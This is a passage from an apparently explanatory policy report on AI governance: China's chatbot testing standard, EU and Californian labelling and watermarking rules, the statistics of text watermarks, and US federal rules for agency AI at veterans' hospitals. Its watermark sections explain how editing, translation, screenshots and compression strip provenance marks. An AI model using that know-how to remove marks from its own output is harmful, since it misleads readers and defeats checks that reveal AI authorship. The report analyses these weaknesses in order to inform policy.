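The most serious objection is that the system makes AI companies enforce political censorship. "Harming the national image" could cover accurate reporting about a scandal, and a company unsure what is prohibited has good reason to block too much. The 5% limit on refusals restrains overblocking only for questions that testers have judged acceptable.

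Under the standard, companies are also to suspend service to people who repeatedly enter "illegal or unhealthy" information. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, providers of "deep synthesis" services, which generate or alter media, must verify users' real identities, for instance through a phone or ID number. A person who keeps asking about a forbidden subject could therefore lose access, and the company would know who they were.

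A government could use the same sample sizes, paired refusal tests and filing numbers without the political categories, and they would work just as well for dangerous medical advice or help with weapons. But political tests are a large part of what a company must pass in China, so the number of approved services is poor evidence of how safe those services are in other respects.

#### Secrecy

China is more open than the United States about its method, since anyone can read the standard, while the White House has kept its August 2026 framework private. It is much less open about results. The Cyberspace Administration of China announces how many services completed filing, but its November notice doesn't include test scores or the number of rejected or withdrawn applications. Keeping the exact questions secret makes sense, as it does for the classified American benchmark, but that doesn't explain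 why the public can't see how many models fail. Without a failure rate, outsiders can't tell whether the test stops unsafe services or only delays them.

#### Cost

For a chatbot that handles only text, people must judge at least 4,000 items of training data, 1,000 answers and 600 responses to the refusal questions. At a minute each, that is about 93 hours of work, which even a small company could afford. The continuing work probably costs more. It includes weekly keyword updates, monthly changes to the question banks, staff to monitor the service, and new assessments after important updates. Many smaller firms can register locally instead of completing the full filing, but they then depend on companies that have completed one.

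CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the standard, doubts that the stricter requirements are enforceable, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models. The personal-information test supports that doubt, because officials who applied it literally to web-scale training data would probably have to fail many models or accept a broad reading of the legal exceptions.

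### The plans announced in November 2026

China has no comprehensive national AI law, and its rules on generative AI are spread across measures and standards. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the country's economic planning agency, told a press conference that the government would speed up work on such a law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that Wang also promised rules on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, together with safety standards and ethical norms for a system's whole life cycle. The agency had already promised in July to speed up work on the law, according to TMTPost (2026).

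The 2025 test standard covers several stages of a public service's life, from collecting data to updating the model. Whole-life standards could go further by applying to models not yet offered to the public, or to systems that companies use only internally. Wang's reported remarks don't make clear whether the new standards will do this or whether they will be mandatory.

Under plans reported by Phoenix, developers and operators would have to strengthen their risk management and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Under the current standard, companies are supposed to fix the problems they find but don't have to publish them, so the new disclosure rule could make the system less secretive, provided that companies disclose to the public and not just to officials. The plans also include transition periods and "sandboxes", in which companies in a particular industry can try new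 products under supervision with more room for error. Officials would review the rules regularly and revise any that are outdated.

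## Labelling of synthetic content in the European Union and California, and whether it works

Since 2 August 2026, the EU and California have both required makers of AI systems to mark what their systems generate. China's labelling rules started eleven months earlier, while Executive Order 14110 only told US agencies to study the subject and write guidance. The European and Californian laws each include a duty to put a mark in the content that software can read and a duty to tell people that AI made what they are seeing or hearing. A video with a hidden mark can still fool viewers, so labelling also depends on platforms showing the mark and on viewers drawing the right conclusion from it.

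### What Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires

#### Marks for machines

Under Article 50(2), a provider whose system generates audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The marks must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable (so that different companies' tools can work with them), as far as technically feasible. The law firm William Fry notes that open-source systems remain fully subject to the article.

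The duty does not apply to systems that only help with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user put in, or to some law enforcement uses. Brightening a photograph would probably count as standard editing, but adding a person to it would not. European Commission guidance also excludes source code, very short strings of characters, output that only other machines process, and intermediate material in closed industrial work such as film production.

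#### Notices for people

A provider must design a chatbot so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Most of the other duties to inform people fall on the deployer, which must disclose two kinds of content:

- **Deepfakes.** These are AI-made or AI-altered images, sound or video that resemble real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic.
- **Some published text.** The duty covers text that informs the public about matters of public interest.

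People must get this information by the time they first see or hear the content. In an obviously artistic, satirical or fictional work, the deployer can give the notice in a way that doesn't spoil the work, for example in the credits. Text needs no notice if it has had human review or editorial control and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper can therefore print an AI-drafted article without a label once an editor has checked it. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so someone who posts a deepfake as a private joke has no duty under Article 50 to label it.

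In the imaginary hospital, the chatbot must make clear to patients that it is a machine. If the hospital generates a realistic video of one of its own doctors demonstrating an inhaler, it must label the video, even if the doctor agreed and the advice is correct. If the chatbot drafts a message and a nurse rewrites it for one patient, the message needs no visible notice, because the hospital doesn't publish it. The chatbot's provider still has to mark the draft, but the mark may become undetectable if the nurse changes most of the words.

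#### Dates and penalties

Systems already on the European Union market had four extra months, until 2 December, to add machine-readable marks. Content in circulation before August does not need a mark, according to the law firm Cobalt. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warns that the rules apply to American companies whose output is used in the EU.

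Companies had little time to study the official interpretation of their duties. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) is dated 20 July, thirteen days before the duties began. The approved guidelines were to apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages.

### The code of practice on marking and labelling

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) is a voluntary code, written by independent experts, for companies that want a clear way to comply. The Commission published it on 10 June. As with the separate code for general-purpose models, following it helps a company demonstrate compliance but is not conclusive evidence.

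A provider that signs the code agrees to do the following:

1. Attach digitally signed metadata to every file whose format allows it.
2. Put an imperceptible watermark in the content as well, because no single technique meets all four legal requirements. Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough there, and text shorter than 200 tokens needs no mark.
3. Offer a free tool that detects the marks. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use, though never to groups such as journalists, researchers and regulators.
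4. By 2 February 2027, make the detection tools work together, for instance by adding a public signal to each file that shows which detector to use.
5. Test the marks before release and regularly afterwards, both against ordinary processing, such as compression, and against deliberate attacks.

The fourth step matters because each company's watermark normally needs its own detector. Without it, a journalist checking a suspicious picture might have to try dozens of tools.

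The fifth step requires companies to demonstrate "low error rates", but the code doesn't say how low, and companies can use internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist. A European regulator will find it harder to say that a company has failed than a Chinese regulator would, because China's testing standard for chatbots sets a pass mark for each test.

Deployers who sign the second part of the code agree to use a label built around the letters "AI". Viewers must be able to notice it without clicking on anything. On a deepfake video it appears at the start and, where possible, at regular intervals, because people may join late or see only a clip. An audio deepfake opens with a short spoken disclaimer. The EU offers a free icon, which it tested on users in several member states. All the designs tested were easy to notice, but those with a word such as "modified" next to the letters were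 significantly clearer and easier to notice.

The European Commission lists 95 signatories to the part for providers and 192 to the part for deployers. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Meta. Meta had refused to sign the code for general-purpose models. In September the list included neither xAI nor the image company Midjourney. Both still have to obey Article 50 if they offer their systems in the EU.

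### California's AI Transparency Act

Governor Newsom signed California's act (SB 942) in September 2024. A 2025 amendment (AB 853) postponed its start from January to August 2026 and added duties for platforms and camera makers. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg noted that the Californian and European rules took effect in the same week.

The act covers providers whose generative systems have more than a million monthly visitors or users and are publicly accessible in California. It applies to images, video and audio but not to text. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in each file that gives the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. They must also offer a free detection tool.

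The act requires the provider only to give users the option of adding a visible notice, which they can decline. The act would therefore allow a political campaign to use a covered service to make a realistic video of an opponent and publish it without a visible label, although other Californian laws may apply. In the European Union, the campaign would have to disclose that the video is a deepfake.

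California has stricter rules than the EU on how platforms handle labelled content. From 1 January 2027, social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users must check files for standard provenance data and show users what they find, and they must not knowingly remove the data. Article 50 places no such duty on platforms, and the European code only encourages them to preserve metadata.

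| | EU: Article 50 | California: AI Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must add hidden marks | Providers of any size | Providers with more than a million monthly users |
| What they must mark | Audio, images, video and text | Audio, images and video |
| Who must add visible notices | Deployers, for deepfakes and some published text | Nobody, but providers must offer users the option |
| Large platforms | No duty under Article 50 | Must show provenance data from 1 January 2027 |
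| Makers of new cameras and recorders | No duty | Must offer provenance marks from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher for a large company | $5,000 per violation, with each day a new violation |

The last duty in the table, for cameras, concerns marking genuine photographs instead of synthetic content. If a camera signs a photograph when somebody takes it, the photographer can later show that it is genuine, even if most fakes carry no mark.

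### India and South Korea

India amended its rules for online intermediaries on 10 February 2026, and the changes took effect on 20 February. The amendment covers realistic synthetic images, sound and video. Services that generate such content must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata or a similar identifier. Large social media platforms must ask users whether a post is synthetic, use technical means to check the answer, and label synthetic posts. The government dropped a draft requirement that the label fill at least 10% of the picture. The amendment also cut the time for removing unlawful content after an official order from 36 hours to three. A platform that ignores the rules risks losing its legal protection against liability for what users post, which could cost it far more than a fine.

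South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies that offer generative AI must tell users in advance that a service uses it and must mark the output as AI-generated. Realistic fakes must carry a notice that people can clearly recognise, while other output may carry a mark that only software can read. Ordinary users who post the output have no labelling duty under the act. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

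### How the marks work

A visible notice is the simplest technique. It needs no special software, but cropping or ordinary reposting can remove it, and viewers cannot tell whether a notice is false.

#### Signed metadata

The main standard for provenance metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. When a generator creates an image, it writes a short record of the image's origin and computes a digital fingerprint of the file. It then signs both with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public certificate to check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. Camera makers and photo editors can add to the record in the same way.

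The signature makes the record hard to forge but doesn't keep it attached to the picture. Many websites discard metadata when they compress an upload, and screenshots don't retain it. The record also covers only the file's history, so a genuine photograph with a false caption would pass the check.

#### Watermarks in images and sound

An image watermark is a pattern of tiny changes spread over many pixels, and an audio watermark is a similar pattern in the sound. People don't notice the changes, but a detector designed for the pattern can find it by combining faint evidence from the whole file. Because the pattern is in the content, it can survive compression, cropping or a screenshot that would remove the metadata.

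A stronger watermark survives more processing but is easier to see or hear. A more sensitive detector finds more marked files but raises more false alarms. A detector that wrongly flags one genuine photograph in 10,000 would flag 100 in every million, and some of those might be evidence of a real crime.

#### Watermarks in text

A language model writes one token at a time, and several choices are often equally good. A text watermark uses those choices to leave a statistical pattern. The United Nations University describes one kind of scheme, in which a secret key selects part of the vocabulary as a "green list" and the model favours listed words when they fit.

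Suppose the list contains a quarter of the words at each point, weighted by how often people use them. A person who doesn't know the key would then land on it about a quarter of the time. In a text of 200 words:

expected number by chance = 200 × 0.25 = 50

standard deviation = √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 6.12

The standard deviation measures how much the count normally varies from one text to another. If a detector finds 90 listed words:

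(90 − 50) / 6.12 ≈ 6.5

The count is 6.5 standard deviations above chance. If each word were an independent trial, fewer than one human-written text in a billion would reach that count.

Shorter texts give much weaker evidence. A 50-word text with the same share of listed words would be only about 3.3 standard deviations above chance, and roughly one human-written text in a thousand would score that high by luck. A university that used this threshold to check 20,000 short answers could expect to accuse about 20 honest students. This is why the European code exempts text under 200 tokens, or about 150 words, and lets companies restrict their text detectors to verified experts.

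Editing also weakens the pattern. If a person replaces half the words in the 200-word text, the new words will be on the list only as often as chance predicts. The number of listed words falls from 90 to about 70, again 3.3 standard deviations above chance.

Anthropic watermarks Claude's text with a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a key and the preceding words determine choices that would otherwise be made with a random number. This doesn't push the model towards a fixed set of words, but a detector can still check for the watermark by comparing the text with what chance would produce. Factual passages and computer code carry less of the watermark because they leave the model fewer free choices.

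When Claude translates a person's essay, it chooses every word, so the translation carries the watermark even though the ideas are entirely the person's. A person who translates Claude's text removes the watermark, because the new words don't carry its pattern.

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) pointed out that a press office using Claude to tidy up or translate its own writing could end up with an AI mark on it. That is correct for translation, but Anthropic expects light proofreading to make too few changes for the mark to register. Even a clear match shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point. Failing to find a match doesn't show that a human wrote the text, because it could be too short, heavily edited or written by another company's model.

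Some critics argue that any influence on word choice must make writing worse. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. Google DeepMind's tests support her view. The company gave watermarked answers to some Gemini users and found no statistically significant difference between ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked answers.

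Users may object to a watermark even if they can't notice it. OpenAI dropped a plan to watermark ChatGPT's text after almost 30% of users in a company survey said they would use the product less, according to Search Engine Journal. A company that watermarks alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. A law that binds all companies removes much of that disadvantage, which is a good argument for making watermarking compulsory. The European requirement also affects users elsewhere, because Anthropic is applying its watermark worldwide until it finds a durable way to limit it by region.

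### Whether generators mark their output

The best count comes from before the duties applied. In *Missing the Mark*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 widely used AI image generators. Only 38% put adequate hidden, machine-readable marks in their images, and 18% had adequate visible labelling of deepfakes.

These figures count systems rather than images, so the share of marked images could be far above 38% if the few largest services mark their output and dozens of small ones don't. Google reported in May 2025 that it had watermarked more than 10 billion pieces of content. The audit is still good evidence that voluntary promises had not made marking standard across the market. Repeating the audit on the same systems now would be a simple way to measure what the law has changed.

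### Whether platforms keep and show the marks

In October 2025, the Washington Post tested whether eight large platforms would label a fake video. It made the video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which attached C2PA metadata to it, and then uploaded it to each platform. Only YouTube gave users any indication that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the video's description, where viewers had to click to find it.

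One video is a small sample, but a larger test the same autumn had similar results. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, published 516 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled about 30% of them. Google and Meta often failed to label content made with their own AI tools, so difficulty reading other companies' marks can't have been the only cause.

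A platform also has a commercial reason not to try very hard to label synthetic content. Uuk summarises a remark by Walter Pasquarelli, a researcher at Cambridge, that engagement drops significantly once people know media is AI-generated.

Incomplete labelling also makes the absence of a label nearly worthless. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 pictures in somebody's feed are AI-generated. If the platform labels 30% of those, 140 AI pictures remain among 940 unlabelled ones:

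140 / 940 ≈ 15%

Before looking for a label, the viewer should put the chance that a picture is artificial at 20%. Seeing no label should lower that estimate only to 15%. If the platform labelled 90% of the AI pictures, only 20 of the 820 unlabelled pictures would be artificial, and the estimate would fall to about 2%. Better marking by generators can't achieve this if platforms discard the marks. California's duty on platforms therefore addresses a larger weakness than anything in Article 50 does, but it won't apply until January.

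### Whether labels change what people believe

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 7,579 Americans, who saw social media posts with or without various labels. Every label reduced belief in the posts' claims, but labels that only described the content as AI-generated had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the post.

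That scepticism also affects true statements. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label lowered their belief in a headline and their willingness to share it, whether or not it was true and whether a human or AI had written it. Labelling a headline "false" had about three times the effect. Readers seemed to assume that AI had written the whole article without supervision. This supports the EU's decision to offer separate "generated" and "modified" icons. It also shows that wrongly labelling genuine reporting would make people believe it less.

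Labelling an argument as AI-written does not seem to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and showed the rest no label. The arguments shifted opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels made no significant difference, although nearly 95% of the people who saw one believed it.

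These findings are compatible. A photograph is evidence only if it shows something that happened, so learning that AI made it gives people a reason to doubt the claim it supports. An argument, however, can be just as good whoever wrote it. A label should therefore be more effective against a fake picture of a flood than against AI-written political messages sent in large numbers.

A warning that a video is fake may not stop it from influencing viewers. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a deepfake in which a person appeared to confess to wrongdoing. In three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants, many who were warned that the video was fake still relied on it when judging the person's guilt, including some who believed the warning. The samples are small and the setting is artificial,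 but the result is a serious problem for a policy that relies on disclosure alone to counter deepfakes.

Labels can also change how people treat unlabelled content. *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU and found that they relied too heavily on labels. Labelling made participants less likely to believe true claims shown with labelled AI images, and more likely to believe false claims shown with unlabelled, human-made images. None of these laws requires an AI label on an old photograph with a misleading caption, so better labelling of AI content could make this kind of deception slightly more effective.

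Most of these experiments measure what people say just after seeing one or a few items. They can't show what happens after people have seen labels on every platform for months, when they may have learned to interpret them better or stopped noticing them. Experiments also show the label to every participant, whereas a notice in a description box has no effect on people who never open it. On current evidence, labels are useful for telling people where a picture came from but are a poor substitute for checking whether a claim is true, removing illegal material or punishing fraud.

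### Bad actors and open-weight models

One objection is that people who want to deceive won't label their fakes. A fraudster who clones a voice to steal money is already breaking the law and has no reason to obey Article 50.

The usual reply is that the hidden marks don't depend on the user's honesty. Most synthetic content probably comes from a few large services, because they are cheap and easy to use, and those services can mark everything by default. A careless fraudster who uses one will leave a mark without meaning to. Marking also helps with the much larger amount of content made without intent to deceive, such as a joke that other people later repost as news.

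The reply is convincing for ordinary content but much weaker for the most harmful content. People who plan a serious deception can look for a tool that adds no marks, so the dangerous fakes are likely to be among the unmarked ones. Even if the large services produced 95% of synthetic images and marked all of them, the remaining 5% could include most of the images used for fraud and blackmail. Viewers who had learned to trust unlabelled pictures would then be easier to deceive.

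Open-weight models make it easier to find a tool that doesn't mark its output, because the developer can't ensure that a modified copy still adds marks. Jordan Maris, a policy analyst at the Open Source Initiative, questioned whether requiring open-source models to implement marking is feasible, but thought it was enough that the duty applies only when someone places a model on the market. That limit protects hobbyists and researchers, but it also leaves private copies largely outside the law.

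The European code encourages developers to build watermarking into their models, so that products other companies build on them have it too. Black Forest Labs, which releases open-weight image models, has signed the code. But developers of open models only have to tell users in the documentation that they shouldn't tamper with metadata marks, and don't have to forbid it.

California goes further by regulating distribution. From January 2027, websites that let Californians download generative systems must not knowingly offer one that fails to add the required disclosures. This could make unmarked models harder to find on the main download sites, though it can't remove copies people already have or reach every site abroad.

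## AI used by US government agencies, with veterans' hospitals as the example

Since 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, has issued memoranda ordering US government agencies to test their riskiest AI before use, monitor it afterwards and stop using it if they can't meet the rules. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the armed forces, reports more AI in the riskiest category than any other agency.

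### The memoranda of 2024 and 2025

OMB acts for the president, so it can instruct agencies without a new law. The AI in Government Act of 2020 also required OMB to issue a memorandum on agencies' use of AI, and the Advancing American AI Act requires agencies to keep inventories of their AI.

OMB issued the first memorandum, M-24-10, in March 2024 under Executive Order 14110. It covered "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. According to Biometric Update's *Federal departments, agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy*, agencies had until 1 December 2024 to adopt minimum practices, unless they obtained an extension. They had to stop using any system they couldn't make compliant. President Trump later revoked the executive order, but this did not cancel the memorandum, as Just Security noted at the time.

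OMB replaced it on 3 April 2025 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchasing. VA official Charles Worthington told colleagues in an internal email that the new policy kept many of the old requirements in slimmer form, and that its message was to "keep doing what we're doing, but go faster". The ACLU (2025), a civil liberties group, has published the email.

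The most important change was to the definition of risky AI. M-24-10 covered systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). M-25-21 covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects rights or safety. M-25-21 was still the governing policy in August 2026, when the government's personnel office issued advice on applying it to hiring.

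### How the duties reach developers

M-25-21 binds only agencies, but agencies buy much of their AI. Brookings found that contractors had helped build 72% of the fully deployed AI uses for which agencies disclosed the origin in 2025.

An agency that must test a product needs some cooperation from the seller. If the agency can't see the model or its data, M-25-21 tells it to question the system and study the answers, or to send the seller test data and get the results. The memorandum also encourages agencies to record a product's known limits and the origin of its training data, and to check that the seller hasn't trained the product on the test questions. A contract can make this advice binding on the seller.

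M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, according to the law firm Ogletree, so agencies may have less leverage over older products. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, set 19 October 2026 as the start date for its own AI-specific contract language. That language includes changes that industry groups had requested, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, told VA and three other agencies to collect lessons from their AI purchases systematically, and all four agreed.

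### The seven minimum practices

M-25-21 lists purposes for which AI is presumed to be high-impact if it is a principal basis for a decision. The health care purposes include diagnosis, risk assessment, treatment and the medical functions of devices. An agency official can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing why a particular use doesn't meet the definition of high-impact AI.

Suppose a veterans' hospital wants software that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy. Apart from any approval the software needs as a medical device, the memorandum requires seven practices:

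1. **Testing before use.** The agency runs tests that reflect real-world results and plans how to reduce the risks. The hospital might try the software on recordings of its own patients, who are older and more often male than the general population.
2. **Impact assessment.** The agency documents the software's purpose, expected benefit, costs, data and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. A colleague who did not help to develop the software looks for gaps, and a named official signs to accept the risk.
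3. **Continuing monitoring.** Staff keep testing the software and reviewing its results. They look for unexpected problems, for instance after an update or a change of camera.
4. **Operator training.** Doctors learn to interpret this particular software, including the kinds of growth that it tends to miss.
5. **Human oversight.** The agency provides oversight suited to the risk and, where practicable, a fail-safe. A doctor should be able to finish the procedure if the software freezes.
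6. **Appeal.** People affected by an AI-enabled decision can get a prompt human review and challenge the result, "when appropriate". This suits a refused benefit better than a missed growth.
7. **Feedback.** Users and the public can comment where appropriate, and the agency takes account of what they say.

The memorandum sets no minimum score, unlike China's standard for chatbots. The official who signs the assessment decides how many missed growths are acceptable.

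Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they followed these practices. If a high-impact use did not comply, the agency had to "safely discontinue" it.

A small, short pilot is exempt if the agency's chief AI officer has approved it and patients can opt out where possible. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system, after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. The officer can't delegate this power, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency must publish a summary of its reasons.

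### VA's inventory

VA's 2025 inventory lists 367 uses of AI. MeriTalk reports that 138 were in use, 21 were pilots, 136 were still being developed or bought, and VA had retired the other 72.

Around the April deadline, VA published an updated version with 90 deployed high-impact uses. These include tools that help review the results of colonoscopies and breast exams, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. According to Air Force Times, VA also gives the high-impact label to its website chatbot and to Ambient AI Scribe, a tool on trial that listens to appointments and drafts the medical notes.

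The inventory also includes REACH VET. Since 2017, this model has identified the 0.1% of veterans at highest risk of suicide so that staff can contact them. Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026) reports that VA released a new version in 2025 with additional risk factors, such as military sexual trauma. OMB's list includes assessing a patient's risk, so VA would have to justify in writing any decision that such a model is not high-impact.

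For each deployed high-impact use, VA answered nine questions about risk management from OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). Seven are multiple-choice, such as whether the agency has tested the system and whether an appeal process exists. For another, the agency selects the steps it took to gather feedback. The agency writes an explanation in its own words only for the question about potential impacts. A veteran can therefore find out whether VA tested its colonoscopy software, but VA doesn't have to report on the form how many growths the software missed.

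Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, said that VA's 2024 inventory had described its safeguards in more detail. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* quotes her as saying that the missing information gave her "a lot less confidence" in the care VA was taking, though she accepted that VA might still be taking care.

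### The inspector general and the chat tools

VA provides two general-purpose chat tools that staff may use with patients' information: VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Clinicians can paste in information about a patient, ask for a draft note or summary, and copy the result into the medical record.

On 15 January 2026 the department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, warned that this was a potential risk to patients. VA OIG's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the department's health care arm had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. Two small teams, collaborating informally, were driving its work on AI in health care and had introduced the chat tools without coordinating with VA's National Center for Patient Safety.

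VA's press secretary replied that clinicians "only use AI as a support tool" and that staff always make the decisions about care. The tools may still need safeguards, because under M-25-21 a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision.

VA OIG's final report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), addressed this question in June. VA had not classed either chat tool as high-impact, so neither had to go through the seven practices. VA's AI leaders compared the tools to search engines, but the inspectors rejected the comparison because the tools write new text rather than find existing pages. Of 135 prompts that staff had shared in an internal app, 79 were clinical, and 56 of those were for writing clinical notes. VA did apply the safeguards to Ambient AI Scribe, which does much the same job.

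The inspectors cited a study of AI-drafted clinical notes with a hallucination rate of 1.5%, meaning that the system had made something up. The study rated 44% of these errors as major, because they could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. That is a major error rate of about 0.66%. If the rate is per sentence and the errors are independent, the chance that a 30-sentence note contains at least one is:

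1 − (1 − 0.0066)^30 ≈ 18%

The real share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in bad notes, and it will vary with the model and the prompt. But even a few per cent would be a lot of notes in a large hospital system, and busy clinicians won't catch every mistake.

VA could not say how often such errors had harmed anyone. The inspectors searched its safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This is poor evidence that the tools are safe, because the reporting form had no category for AI and VA had no way to tell which notes AI had drafted.

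After the January warning, VA put a patient safety representative on its AI assessment subcommittee and planned to add an AI category to the reporting system. The inspectors recommended that VA define which clinical uses of the chat tools are allowed, consider giving the tools the same safeguards as Ambient AI Scribe, and build AI into existing safety programmes. VA accepted all three recommendations, one of them only "in principle". It promised guidance on testing, impact assessments, monitoring and training, with a target date of April 2027. That is a year after the deadline VA would have faced if it had classed the tools as high-impact.

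One VA leader told the inspectors that the guidance was to "minimize unnecessary levels of bureaucratic oversight". This is a fair reading of M-25-21, which directs agencies to remove bureaucratic obstacles to AI as well as to manage its risks.

### Other agencies after the deadline

Most of the evidence about other agencies comes from journalists and researchers who compared published inventories, not from auditors who examined the systems. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies in April 2026 and returned to Homeland Security's inventory in July in *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

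| Agency | Position after 3 April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labor | Said it had paused or ended every use that fell short |
| NASA | Had not finished monitoring plans or an independent review for its one high-impact use |
| State | Gave no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use as not high-impact, and its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
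| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses |
| Homeland Security | Published no update until July |
| Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services | Had published no update when FedScoop checked |

In Homeland Security's update, Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence plate reader back to "pilot", although it had been operational since September 2025, and deleted the entries about its safeguards. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool without explanation and deleted the entries about that tool's safeguards too. But the department raised one airport screening tool to high-impact and described its safeguards.

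Brookings counted 445 high-impact uses across the government and found that more than 85% of the deployed ones lacked some required information. VA's 90 deployed uses are at least 20% of all deployed high-impact uses, so if VA's update had completed all of their entries, no more than 80% could lack information. Brookings therefore either used data from before the update or judged some of VA's answers incomplete.

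Formal audits have covered narrower questions. In March, GAO (2026) found that OMB's guidance did not fully address the privacy risks of AI. GAO also found that the Small Business Administration had not reported its AI uses consistently (Collins, 2026).

### Whether self-assessment weakens the duties

As written, M-25-21's testing duties are the strongest the US executive has issued. Executive Order 14110 made developers report the safety tests they had run, and Executive Order 14409 invites them to submit models for review. Under M-25-21, the tests are mandatory and agencies must stop using systems that don't comply. The deadline also seems to have had some effect. For example, VA moved four high-impact uses out of deployment. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights advocacy group, notes that most of the practices survived a change of president, which he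 takes as a sign of wide support.

The objection is that agencies assess their own systems. The same agency classifies a system, tests it, reviews the assessment and accepts the risk. Agencies can also waive requirements, but they have rarely done so. FedScoop found one waiver at the Energy Department, for a document search tool, although the tool wasn't classed as high-impact.

Agencies have little need for waivers when they can classify a system as not high-impact. They did this for 110 uses that OMB presumed to be high-impact. Brookings also compared the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that agencies had downgraded 32 uses, including nine law enforcement tools at the Justice Department. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision.

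The personnel office's advice of August 2026 could widen this gap. Under it, AI used to help evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the evidence and reasoning before adopting the result. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Anex-Ries replies that a tool that summarises candidates and makes recommendations will still strongly influence who gets the job. An official with 400 applications to read may not independently review the evidence for each one.

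There is a reasonable case for a narrow definition, because agencies have few AI specialists and a full impact assessment for every tool that edits emails would waste their time. Friedler suggests asking instead whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. This test is easier to apply but would cover far more systems.

For clinical work, the broader test seems better. A chatbot's draft note would not count as the principal basis for a prescription, but a note that leaves out a drug allergy can still harm a patient who relies on it. VA's experience with chat tools also shows the value of an outside check, since the department began involving its patient safety staff only after the inspectors intervened. But an inspector general can only recommend changes, and M-25-21 gives the public no rights, so a veteran harmed by a faulty note would have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

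## AI medical devices and the US Food and Drug Administration

A veterans' hospital that buys software to spot growths during a colonoscopy must test it under the White House budget office's rules. Separately, the maker of a medical device generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it to any customer, unless the device is low-risk. A statute requires this review, and the FDA, unlike the officials who run the voluntary reviews of frontier models, can keep a product off the market. But the requirement covers only software that counts as a device, and Congress has excluded a good deal of clinical software.

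### When clinical software is a device

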